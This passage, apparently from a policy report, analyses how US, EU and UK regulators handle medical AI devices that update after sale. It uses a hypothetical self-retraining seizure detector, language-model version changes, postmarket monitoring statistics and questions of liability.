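The FDA's guidance distinguishes automatic updates from those that involve human review. It also distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that under the current version, makers must still specify whether updates are automatic and whether they are global or local. The Pennsylvania detector's updates would be automatic and local.

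The FDA says it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the updates can do, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency before applying. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify any local changes.

The guidance mentions differences between individual patients, so it doesn't rule out per-patient learning. But none of its worked examples involves a device that retrains itself. The closest is software that recommends ventilator settings, which the maker retrains to suit particular hospitals. The maker checks the results against patients' outcomes and installs the new version only where it applies. A hospital can supply data from many patients for this check, whereas a seizure detector adapted to one person can be checked only against that person's seizures.

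The same example shows how strictly the FDA reads a plan. If the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol, it needs a new application, even though the plan included the change itself. Similarly, a maker authorised to test a detector against neurologists' readings couldn't switch to patients' answers just because the neurologists were too expensive.

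Labelling is another practical problem. The FDA wants users to have information about the version they are using, including local changes. If every patient has a different detector, a printed leaflet can't provide this. A page in the app could show when the detector last changed and how it performed in tests.

### UpDoc's plan

The plan that the FDA authorised with UpDoc is much more conventional. People make the changes, and nothing suggests that the product would adapt itself. The FDA lists these five of the plan's six categories:

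| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Target glucose range; number of readings to average; maximum dose a clinician can set; symptoms that count as hypoglycaemia |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales, which set the dose from the current glucose reading |
| Interface | Spanish and Mandarin; new layouts |
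| Data entry | Apple HealthKit; new glucose monitors; additional voice commands |

Each change must pass all its automated software tests, including *regression tests*, which check that older functions still work. Experts review the clinical and technical effects, and UpDoc tests the new version with users where the risk warrants it. The company must also tell patients and clinicians what has changed.

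The dosing logic has to remain deterministic, but changing it can still change a patient's dose. Suppose a patient's last three readings are 150, 124 and 120 mg/dL, and the software raises the dose when the average is above 130. The average is about 131, so the dose goes up. If UpDoc changed the default to two readings, the average would be 122 and the dose would stay the same. Both versions are deterministic, and a software test could confirm that each does its arithmetic correctly. Whether two readings are enough is a clinical question, which is why the expert review is needed.

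Some of the planned changes are also larger than the word "adjustment" suggests. Carbohydrate counting and sliding scales would add new ways to calculate a dose. The plan requires these changes to leave "core clinical decision-making" unchanged, but it isn't obvious how UpDoc could add a new calculation without changing some decisions. The public summary doesn't explain which decisions count as core.

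A 100% pass rate is a more suitable requirement for unit conversion than for understanding speech. Testers can expect software to convert glucose units correctly every time, and the plan allows no conversion errors. Speech is less predictable, and even if a new Mandarin voice interface recorded 300 spoken readings without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 1%.

None of the five listed categories covers replacing a language model. If UpDoc uses one and wants to switch to another, it would have to decide whether the switch could significantly affect safety and, if so, submit a new 510(k). The unlisted sixth category might cover the switch, but a plan that allowed it would need a way to measure how accurately the new model interprets what patients say.

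### Can a plan cover learning from one patient?

UpDoc's changes can be written down before they happen, while a detector's new weights depend on answers that the patient hasn't given yet. This suggests a simple argument against using a plan for the Pennsylvania system:

1. A plan must specify its changes in advance.
2. Learning from an individual patient produces changes that nobody has specified.
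3. Therefore, a plan can't cover learning from an individual patient.

A device's maker can specify changes without knowing the new weights in advance. The plan for the FDA's hospital monitor does this by setting out the data, the retraining method and the performance that the new version must achieve. By the same reasoning, the FDA could authorise the Pennsylvania detector's updating procedure, with limits on what it can change and rules for when it must stop.

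This reply correctly describes what specifying a change involves, but the maker also has to verify the result. The hospital monitor's maker can collect enough cases to show that sensitivity has stayed within the margin, but the Pennsylvania patients each had too few seizures for a maker to show this for one person's detector.

Testing the procedure on many patients can show that updates rarely make a detector worse, but not that they never do. Regulators accept this kind of uncertainty with most treatments, since few work equally well for everyone. But a patient whose update goes wrong has lost a detector that worked, and may not know it. The test also provides little evidence about patients unlike those who took part, such as people with a rarer kind of seizure.

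Limiting what the software can learn is a stronger answer. If the retraining program could only choose one of five alarm thresholds, the maker could test all five before release, so every version a patient might receive would be specified and verified. The argument would then fail completely, even though nobody would know in advance which threshold a patient would get.

Five thresholds may be too few to remove many false alarms. A maker could let the weights change more freely but keep the original detector running, and stop the retrained one from overriding the original's strongest detections. Suppose the original catches 83 of 100 seizures in a test and gives 60 of them a probability above 0.9. If its alarms above 0.9 always go through, sensitivity on those 100 seizures can't fall below 60%, whatever the patient answers. But any false alarms above 0.9 would also remain.

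The FDA would still have to decide whether 60% was an acceptable worst case. It probably wouldn't be for convulsive seizures, so the maker might have to set a lower cut-off for those. But this is an ordinary judgement about risk, and the maker can give the FDA the relevant number before any patient uses the device.

The argument is therefore sound for a detector that can change without limit and is checked only against the patient's own answers, but much weaker for one with tested boundaries. Section 515C doesn't specify which case applies to a particular device. Paulsen's list of what the FDA "would likely consider" for adaptive algorithms begins with how specific the changes can be.

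### A plan for the Pennsylvania detector

Goldblum and colleagues have not published a change control plan. The following outline shows what one might contain, with invented numbers:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The original detector and the phone's filter, shown to be safe and effective without retraining |
| Permitted change | Weekly retraining of the last few layers for one patient, to reduce false alarms |
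| Fixed boundary | The retrained detector can't silence any detection that the original scores above 0.9 |
| Outside the plan | Seizure prediction, medication advice, control of stimulation, new types of electrode |
| Training labels | Patients' answers, with a specialist checking any strong detection that the patient denies |
| Tests before release | Sensitivity on a library of other people's seizures; this patient's confirmed seizures; false alarms on this patient's recent EEG |
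| Release | A test alarm after each update, a notice in the app, and the option to refuse |
| Stopping rules | Pause after two failed updates in a row, a missed seizure or a change of medication |
| Way back | A clinician or the software can restore the original detector |

Retraining every three hours would make little sense here, because most patients would have given few new answers by then. It would also give a bad version more chances to pass the tests. Suppose a detector that has become too insensitive has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If weekly retraining produced such a detector every time and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passed within a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. At eight attempts a day, the chance would reach 34% on the first day. This is why retraining pauses after two failures in a row.

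For the library test, the maker could compare the two detectors on the same 300 seizures. Let *b* be the number that only the original catches and *c* the number that only the retrained one catches. An approximate upper limit on the loss of sensitivity, with 95% confidence, is

(*b* − *c*)/300 + 1.645 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/300] / 300

If the plan allows a loss of five percentage points and the retrained detector catches no new seizures, the detector could miss nine that the original caught and still pass, with an upper limit on the loss of 4.6 points, but it would fail if it missed ten. The library should contain enough convulsive seizures for a separate, stricter test, because missing nine convulsive seizures would be much worse than missing nine brief focal ones.

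This test would reveal a detector that had lost its general ability to recognise seizures, but it could miss a failure to recognise the patient's own, which may look unlike any in the library. The retrained detector would therefore also have to detect every confirmed seizure that the original detected in that patient. With only one or two such seizures, this check is weak, which is another reason to keep the fixed boundary.

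The training labels would probably be the hardest part to defend. The FDA asks makers whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's own errors. In the Pennsylvania system they aren't, because patients confirm or deny only the events that the detector has flagged. A specialist who reviews the denials can correct some labels but won't see seizures that the detector missed. One solution is to start the device during a hospital stay, when staff read the whole EEG, and keep those recordings for testing later versions.

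The impact assessment would then have to cover this problem together with the others. Fewer alarms mean fewer questions, which leaves fewer labels for the next update. The published results aren't enough to set the numbers in this plan, so a maker would need a larger study first.

### When the foundation model's owner makes the change

A maker can control when its own detector retrains, but it may not control the language model that talks to the patient. According to Hall Render, a foundation model from another company can affect which questions a device refuses to answer, what content it allows and how it formats its output. Any of these could affect safety. A stricter content policy might stop an epilepsy app from discussing a missed dose of medication. A change in format might cause the next program to read "1,180" where the model used to write "118.0".

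The simplest protection is *version pinning*, in which the maker sets the device to use one exact version of the model instead of whichever is newest. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and the maker then has to move to a new one on the supplier's schedule. A maker can avoid this by running its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, although it then has to maintain that copy.

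A contract can require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a version. The notice is useful only if it gives the maker enough time to test the replacement and, if necessary, get it authorised. Even with a good contract, the supplier may make an urgent security fix without notice, so the maker also needs to detect unannounced changes.

In October 2024 the founder of Innolitics asked the FDA whether running the same performance test every night would be enough. Suppose the test has 200 questions, the model normally gets 1% of them wrong (an average of two a night), and the maker investigates whenever there are six or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every two months. If an unannounced update tripled the error rate to 3%, the maker would have a 56% chance of detecting the change on the first night and a 91% chance within three nights,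 assuming each night's errors were independent.

Nightly tests can detect a change in the model fairly quickly, but patients would be using the changed model in the meantime. The tests would also miss any new fault that their questions don't cover. They are therefore best used as a backup for pinning and notice clauses.

The FDA has not settled how to regulate such changes. Its August 2026 discussion paper asks how makers should detect and respond to them, and suggests repeating the original benchmarks on the modified device. A PCCP might cover a planned move to a newer model if it named the tests the replacement had to pass. Such a plan would be harder to justify than UpDoc's list, because a new language model can change every reply at once.

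The FDA also suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file would cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of people, safeguards, audit logs and commitments to give notice of updates.

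Applied Clinical Trials reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It could still save reviewers from working with almost no information about the model. It would help the device maker less, because the maker has to analyse the risks but might never see the confidential parts. Developers may not want to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose", but Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer attract medical customers. The commitment to give notice of updates is probably the most valuable item, and a device maker can try to get that by contract without waiting for the FDA.

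### European rules in December 2026

The European Union has a law written partly for systems that keep learning, but the relevant parts don't yet apply to medical devices. Here is where the main European rules stood in early December 2026:

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Change control plans under the Medical Device Regulation | Proposed; vote in the European Parliament due in December 2026 |
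| Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended (Great Britain) | Apply |

Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), independent organisations designated by governments, called *notified bodies*, assess most devices other than those with the lowest risk. Once a notified body has assessed a device's technical file, the maker needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The MDR has no general equivalent of section 515C.

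The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. However, for a system that continues to learn after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the original assessment. This exception resembles a PCCP and leads to the same dispute about whether an updating procedure determines its results in advance.

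Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Pennsylvania app is a clear example of such a feedback loop, because the detector's alerts determine which events patients get to label. To comply, a maker might have to ask patients about some events that the detector hadn't flagged, or have specialists label part of the EEG independently. US law has no equally direct provision, although the FDA's question about correlated errors concerns a similar problem.

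These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 August 2028, compared with 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment. EU lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

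The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell a device before August 2028 and not be subject to these duties until it made such a change. For a detector that retrains itself, someone would have to decide whether the design includes the weights or only the procedure that updates them.

Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. The European Commission had proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of its duties would not apply to them directly. Lawmakers rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. It wants the AI requirements applied through device law alone, so that makers have one set of rules to follow.

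The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission reduce particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. It would currently be hard to argue that device law does so for planned changes, because the MDR doesn't provide for them.

This may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of the MDR that includes change control plans. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, a maker would agree a plan with its notified body and then introduce the planned changes without new approval. The plans could also cover changes to the maker's quality system. A consistent standard for something as new as per-patient learning might be harder to apply in Europe, which has many notified bodies, than in the United States, where a single agency reviews every plan.

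The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree before the revision can take effect. Until then, a plan authorised in the United States might not spare European makers a notified body's review.

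### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has its own device rules, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in both and has supported change control plans for several years. In October 2023 it published joint principles for these plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Under the principles, which don't change the law, plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users.

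The MHRA's programme of reforms for software and AI also covers planned changes to devices. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* describes the EU's proposals as moving closer to current policy in Great Britain. If the EU and Great Britain adopt similar plans, a maker might be able to prepare one set of evidence for both markets. But a policy doesn't authorise a change, so a maker still has to meet the regulations in force when it releases the new version.

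Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how AI products might meet the rules. Some of the early products were built on language models. Taking part doesn't give a company permission to sell its device, but it lets regulators see how a product behaves before they write rules for it. A self-retraining seizure detector would be a useful case. Its maker could bring a draft plan and recordings labelled by experts, run months of simulated updates, and find out with the regulator whether the stopping rules work.

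## Monitoring, supervision and responsibility in use

A stopping rule protects patients only if someone notices that the device has got worse, and a device can get worse without any fault in its software. FDA minutes of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting describe an AI tool used at UC San Diego Health to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. At first it influenced clinical decisions in 20% of cases. Better COVID tests then made it redundant, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

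Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the FDA urged makers of AI devices in early 2025 to write monitoring plans. A plan would set out how the maker collects data, detects a change in performance, looks for the cause and corrects it. To detect a change, the August 2026 discussion paper suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples, and monitoring the statistics for drift.

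### Benchmarks, samples and running totals

When a maker repeats its benchmarks, it compares the new scores with the pass marks it used before release, as Innolitics explains. This can reveal that a new version of a language model has become worse at familiar questions. Because the questions stay the same, the comparison can't detect changes in the patients, such as an altered EEG caused by a new drug.

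Reviewing real cases avoids this problem, but Dale Webster of Google told the FDA's committee that judging generated text requires people, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and expensive. If 1,000 patients used an epilepsy app that sent each patient 14 messages a day, as the Pennsylvania app did, they would receive 98,000 messages a week. If one in 1,000 messages were unsafe, patients would get about 98 unsafe messages a week, but a clinician who read a random 500 would have only a 39% chance of seeing any.

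Reviewers can improve those odds by picking out conversations that mention injury, medication or despair. They still need a random sample to get an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The FDA is also asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

Statistical monitoring works best for small errors that happen often. For example, an insulin app might repeat each spoken glucose reading back to the patient, and patients might normally correct 2% of them, or about 20 of 1,000 readings a day. Suppose an update to the speech software raises the rate to 2.5%, or 25 a day. If the maker investigates only on days with 34 or more corrections, it will take about three weeks on average to notice.

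A running total, like the one that the Pennsylvania software used to detect seizures, is faster:

*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + corrections today − 22.5)

The number 22.5 is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the maker wants to detect. If the maker investigates when *S* passes 20, it will notice the change in a little over a week. Either rule would cause a needless investigation at most about once a year. But both count only the mistakes that patients notice and correct, so they miss any mistake a patient accepts by saying "yes" without listening.

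The committee also recommended comparing the data a device receives with the data it was trained on. For a seizure monitor, this might mean checking how often electrodes come loose or how strong the signal is. The comparison can give a warning before anyone knows whether performance has suffered, though many changes in the data are harmless.

### Why missed seizures are harder to monitor

Consider an invented patient who wears a monitor at home and has 10 seizures a month. An update makes the detector less sensitive:

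| | Month before the update | Month after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the log | 23 | 11 |
| Alarms that match a seizure | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms | 15 | 5 |
| Precision | 35% | 55% |
| Missed seizures | 2 | 4 |
| Missed seizures in the log | 0 | 0 |

The log alone is not enough to tell whether the monitor has improved. The number of real alarms has fallen from eight to six, but that could be because the patient had a better month.

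A specialist can check the 11 alarms in about 11 minutes by looking at a minute of EEG for each. The four missed seizures could be anywhere in 720 hours of recording. The specialist would need to read about 380 randomly chosen hours to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Pooling data from many patients helps, but the estimate of sensitivity remains imprecise. If the maker had a thousand patients like this one, specialists reading 1,000 random hours of their EEG would find about 14 seizures, of which the detector would have caught about 8. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 33% to 79%. The maker could only just conclude that sensitivity had fallen from 80%, and it would know almost nothing about any single patient.

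A less laborious method is to run a second detector in the background that flags anything remotely suspicious but never sounds an alarm. If it flagged 200 one-minute clips in the month, and these included three of the four missed seizures, a specialist could find those three in under three and a half hours. The committee supported using several models to check one another. The method fails when both detectors miss the same kind of seizure, so specialists should still read some randomly chosen EEG. The method also requires the device to keep the raw signal, because a monitor that saves only the minutes around each alarm, to spare its battery or memory, discards the recordings of seizures it missed.

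### What adverse-event reports capture

US rules require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Patients and individual doctors can report problems but don't have to.

This system is reasonably good at capturing dramatic harms with an obvious link to the device, such as a burn under a sensor, and it can also capture clear software faults. It is poor at showing how often something goes wrong, because the reports don't include the number of people who used the device without trouble.

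Reporting is even worse at capturing failures that look like normal operation. For example, the FDA's database has four reports for all seizure monitors of EpiMonitor's kind, while EpiMonitor alone missed four convulsive seizures in one study of 35 people. Those misses may not have met the legal threshold for a report. A monitor with a sensitivity of 95% misses one seizure in twenty when it is working as labelled, and a family cannot tell an expected miss from a malfunction.

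The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to update its adverse-event system for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A useful adverse-event report for a device that learns would include the version running on the patient's device, any stored notes the language model had used, and the raw signal from the hours around the event. Without these, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the failure, because the device could have retrained again by the time anyone investigates.

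### How well people catch AI errors

According to the committee's minutes, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners described a study of 3,000 radiology reports in which generative AI had drafted the radiologist's conclusions. A panel of radiologists found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, including wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body and missed findings. After radiologists reviewed and edited the drafts, the rate fell to 1%, although the minutes elsewhere give it as 0.5%. Review therefore removed between 79% and 90% of the errors.

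This is good evidence that expert review can work, and Kottler concluded that generative AI may not be suited to working alone in radiology. But the radiologists had unusually favourable conditions. They were experts in the task, checked every draft, and could compare the text with the scan, unlike a doctor who sees only an insulin app's log.

The volume of work is also very different. At 15 seconds per message, reading every message the invented epilepsy app sent to its 1,000 patients would take 58 hours a day. A clinician could review only a fraction of the messages, and the radiology figures don't apply to those that nobody reads.

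Clinicians' corrections are an imperfect measure of how often a device's software is wrong. Peter Elkin, a member of the committee, cautioned that one clinician's correction is not always the truth. A tired reviewer who changes nothing would also make the software appear error-free. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags. A device maker could likewise put known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60%, the maker can take that into account when interpreting a month with few corrections.

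### What patients, hospitals and makers can do

Unlike clinicians, patients are present for every conversation with their device. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked the committee to treat patients as part of the oversight of AI tools and to give them a structured way to report errors. She also recommended training patients and said family members could help. Patient reporting would work well for mistakes that people can see, such as a dose that differs from the one their doctor discussed, but badly for seizures that patients don't remember. A partner might notice those seizures, but many people with epilepsy sleep alone.

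Hospitals know things about their equipment and patients that a device's maker may not. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham told the committee that local monitoring typically reveals when a change in a scanner's settings has made an AI tool perform worse. Clinicians then restore the old settings or stop using the tool for that purpose. Dreyer suggested that the FDA consider giving formal duties to the organisations that use AI devices as well as to those that make them.

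Thomas Maddox, another participant, warned that small and rural hospitals often lack the data systems for this kind of monitoring, so heavier requirements could leave their patients without AI tools. Shared registries would reduce the burden, because hospitals would send in their data and get an analysis back. Even a well-staffed hospital can no longer observe how a seizure monitor performs once the patient takes it home.

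Only the maker can compare all patients and all versions, provided the devices send their data back. If an update harms 2% of users, each affected patient may attend a different hospital, so no single clinic will see the pattern, though the maker could find it within hours.

However, the maker has a commercial interest in the answer. It decides how many extra false alarms justify an investigation and whether a missed seizure counts as a malfunction or as expected performance. A company can make these decisions honestly and still lean towards the interpretation that keeps its product on sale. The FDA's idea of using independent clinicians for sampled review would help, especially if someone other than the maker chose the samples. Setting the thresholds before release would also leave much less room for argument.

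### Utah's staged pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces supervision in stages. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Stage | What a physician does | Highest error rate compatible with a clean record |
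|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses the same 95% limit as the tests before release and assumes that physicians recognise every bad prescription. Detection becomes slower in the final stage. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 2%, they would have a 33% chance of seeing a mistake in any given week and would take about three weeks, on average, to see the first one.

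That delay seems acceptable for acne creams because the likely harms are mild, patients can usually see them, and they normally end when treatment stops. The short list also limits what the AI can get wrong, much as UpDoc's dose caps do.

The scheme would transfer less easily to the Pennsylvania detector. If the same software treats 500 acne patients, each decision is evidence about the next. This is much less true of 500 detectors each retrained on a different patient. Reviewing a decision afterwards is also less useful when the detector has failed to signal a convulsion. For stimulation, a physician could approve each setting in advance during the first stage, but in the second stage the patient might fall before the physician reviews the setting.

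A version for adaptive devices could count seizures or setting changes instead of patients, and return to the first stage after a major update. In the FDA committee's discussion, Steven Posnack proposed a similar "prescale" phase between testing and national release, in which a device would be used on a limited scale under controlled conditions.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA's discussion paper raises a broader version of this idea, asking whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The argument for doing so can be set out as follows:

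1. Tests before sale can't settle how an open-ended or adaptive device will behave with patients.
2. Monitoring after sale can find the failures that those tests miss.
3. Makers can correct these failures before they do much harm.
4. Makers will carry out the monitoring, and the FDA can compel them if they don't.
5. Keeping a useful device off the market also harms patients.
6. So the FDA should sometimes accept weaker evidence before sale in return for stronger monitoring.

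Few people dispute that a premarket study leaves uncertainty about how a device will perform in use. Innolitics describes such a study as a snapshot of one version in one population, taken months before launch. A regulator could respond to this uncertainty by limiting what the device can do, for instance by requiring the original detector to keep running beside a retrained one.

The second premise holds for failures that are common and visible, such as false alarms, but not for missed seizures unless someone reviews the raw signal. Rare events are also hard to detect. If a device causes one severe injury per 1,000 patient-years, a maker needs about 3,000 patient-years of use for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 500 users, that takes six years, and the device may have changed many times by then.

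Patients can also be harmed before anyone detects the problem, which is the main objection to the third premise. Suppose an update makes a monitor miss 10 more convulsive seizures in every 100, each patient has one such seizure a month, and the pattern becomes clear after 30 extra misses. That takes nine days with 1,000 users and six months with 50. In both cases, patients have 30 convulsions without an alarm that the monitor would have given before the update.

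A limited release therefore reduces the harm that occurs while the maker confirms the cause of the problem and restores the old version, but not the harm that must occur before the problem is detected. If confirming the cause and restoring the old version take a month, the larger release leads to another 100 missed seizures and the smaller one to five.

The fourth premise depends on enforcement. Innolitics argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway, and that paying for evidence out of sales is easier than raising the money beforehand. The funding argument is fair for small companies, which can run out of money before they reach the market. But Innolitics helps companies get devices through FDA review, so it would benefit from the change. Dreyer told the committee that many cleared AI devices still lack sufficient oversight in real use, which suggests that goodwill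 isn't enough. A company whose device sells poorly might cut its monitoring budget first, or go out of business while patients still have the implant.

Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal authority to implement the ideas for monitoring devices after sale. Existing quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, but performance can drift even when nobody has changed anything. Lenz also notes that FDA guidance on approvals and De Novo requests already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use this option. The FDA could strengthen enforcement by issuing authorisations that expire unless the maker submits its monitoring results by a set date.

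The fifth premise is true of any device that works. But how much harm a delay does depends on how much good the device does, which weaker premarket evidence leaves uncertain. Delaying an excellent seizure monitor by a year would be a serious loss, but delaying one that misses half of all convulsions might benefit its future users.

Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward is most reasonable when a failure would be frequent, easy to see and reversible. For example, an app that sometimes gives a confusing explanation of a chart could go on sale with modest evidence and good monitoring. The argument is much weaker for a monitor's sensitivity to convulsive seizures and for the range of currents a stimulator can use, because failures there are hard to see or immediately harmful. Makers should have to establish that sensitivity and range before sale. If a device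 has both kinds of function, the FDA could accept less evidence before sale for one and not the other.

### What the public comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Several of these groups had already given their views at the 2024 committee meeting or in response to a separate FDA request on real-world monitoring, which closed in December 2025.

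In its October 2026 comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to give companies credit for human supervision. It argues that a device's risk rating should reflect how its output actually leads to clinical action, including whether a person reviews the output and how qualified that person is. It also objects to treating every patient-facing function as riskier, because information that a patient brings to a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose today.

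The best argument for this position is that companies have less reason to build safeguards that don't affect the rating. The radiology study supports giving some credit for expert review. But the credit should depend on evidence that the reviewers catch errors, because a clinician who glances at a log once a week may catch very few.

Device makers have mostly argued that the FDA needs no new powers. AdvaMed (2024), an industry trade association, called the existing framework sufficient and suggested adapting change control plans to generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that in the 2025 round, device companies again preferred existing rules, and industry groups opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device.

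The practical case for setting monitoring requirements by device type is strong. The FDA can already attach special controls to a type of device, and its official Jessica Paulsen gave the committee the example of sepsis software with a required plan for monitoring performance after sale. A universal rule would impose the same work on software whose mistakes hardly matter. However, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology disagrees with AdvaMed and thinks the FDA's pathways need updating. Radiologists have used AI devices for longer than most doctors, so their view deserves some weight.

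The Consumer Technology Association, another industry group, also opposes burdensome mandates. In a letter to the FDA from an earlier stage of the debate, however, it acknowledges that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools after release, or how. It recommends partnerships between the FDA, developers and healthcare organisations.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. This argument is persuasive for anything inside the software. A doctor can't inspect a model's weights, doesn't know when a supplier has replaced the model, and sees too few patients to notice a small decline in performance. Making doctors responsible for errors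 they can't detect would probably lead them to avoid useful devices or approve outputs without really checking them.

The AHA, whose members include nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations (AHA, 2025), filed its recommendations on 19 October 2026 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In the earlier round, it had supported something close to the FDA's exchange. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers, reports that the AHA suggested letting makers submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, in return for a simpler clearance process. Hospitals would then get new devices sooner, while makers would have to write the plans.

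Patients and consumer groups have asked for stronger protection. In the 2025 round, patients called for better reporting after release. At the 2024 meeting, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen proposed that the FDA presume some generative AI devices to be class III or create new, more rigorous routes for them. He also called for makers to disclose when a device uses generative AI, and warned that companies that conceal harms could face serious legal consequences.

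The strongest reason to take this position seriously is that patients bear the risk and have the least information about it. If the FDA lets a monitor go on sale while its sensitivity is uncertain, the people wearing it are helping to produce the missing evidence. They should at least know this and be able to see the results. But stricter rules, such as requiring a full approval study, might keep a good, inexpensive monitor from people who now have none.

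### Who is responsible for harm?

The FDA's powers mostly concern manufacturers. Sonja Fulmer, an FDA official, told the committee that device manufacturers fall within the agency's purview, but that it wants to learn how others might share responsibility. According to RAPS, the agency's advisers had disagreed over whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate how doctors practise. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego favoured shared responsibility, with hospitals doing local testing and monitoring. The 2026 paper raises the question again, asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

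A sensible starting point is to assign responsibility to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. Applied to some failures of these devices, it gives different answers:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A new version of the language model falsely reassures a patient | The maker, by testing the new version or keeping the old one |
| An insulin plan has a maximum dose that is far too high | The clinician who set it, unless the software made the mistake easy |
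| A hospital changes its recording equipment and the detector gets worse | The hospital, if the maker had warned it about such changes |
| A patient denies seizures they can't remember, and retraining removes those alarms | The maker, because amnesia after seizures is well known |

The last case matters most for a device that learns from its patients. The maker chose to train on answers from people whose condition affects their memory, and it could have checked those answers against the EEG. The patient had no comparable way to prevent the error, which weakens any argument that the patient is at fault for supplying the wrong label.

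Courts may divide responsibility differently, and in the United States, how a device reached the market affects whether an injured patient can sue. Patients can generally bring claims against the maker of a cleared device under state law, but the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks most claims that a device with full FDA approval should have been safer than the FDA required. The usual justification is that the agency has already examined the safety evidence in depth. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence for an approved brain stimulator in return for monitoring, patients could have less proof of safety before the implant and little chance of compensation afterwards. Congress or the FDA would need to consider that before extending the exchange to implants.
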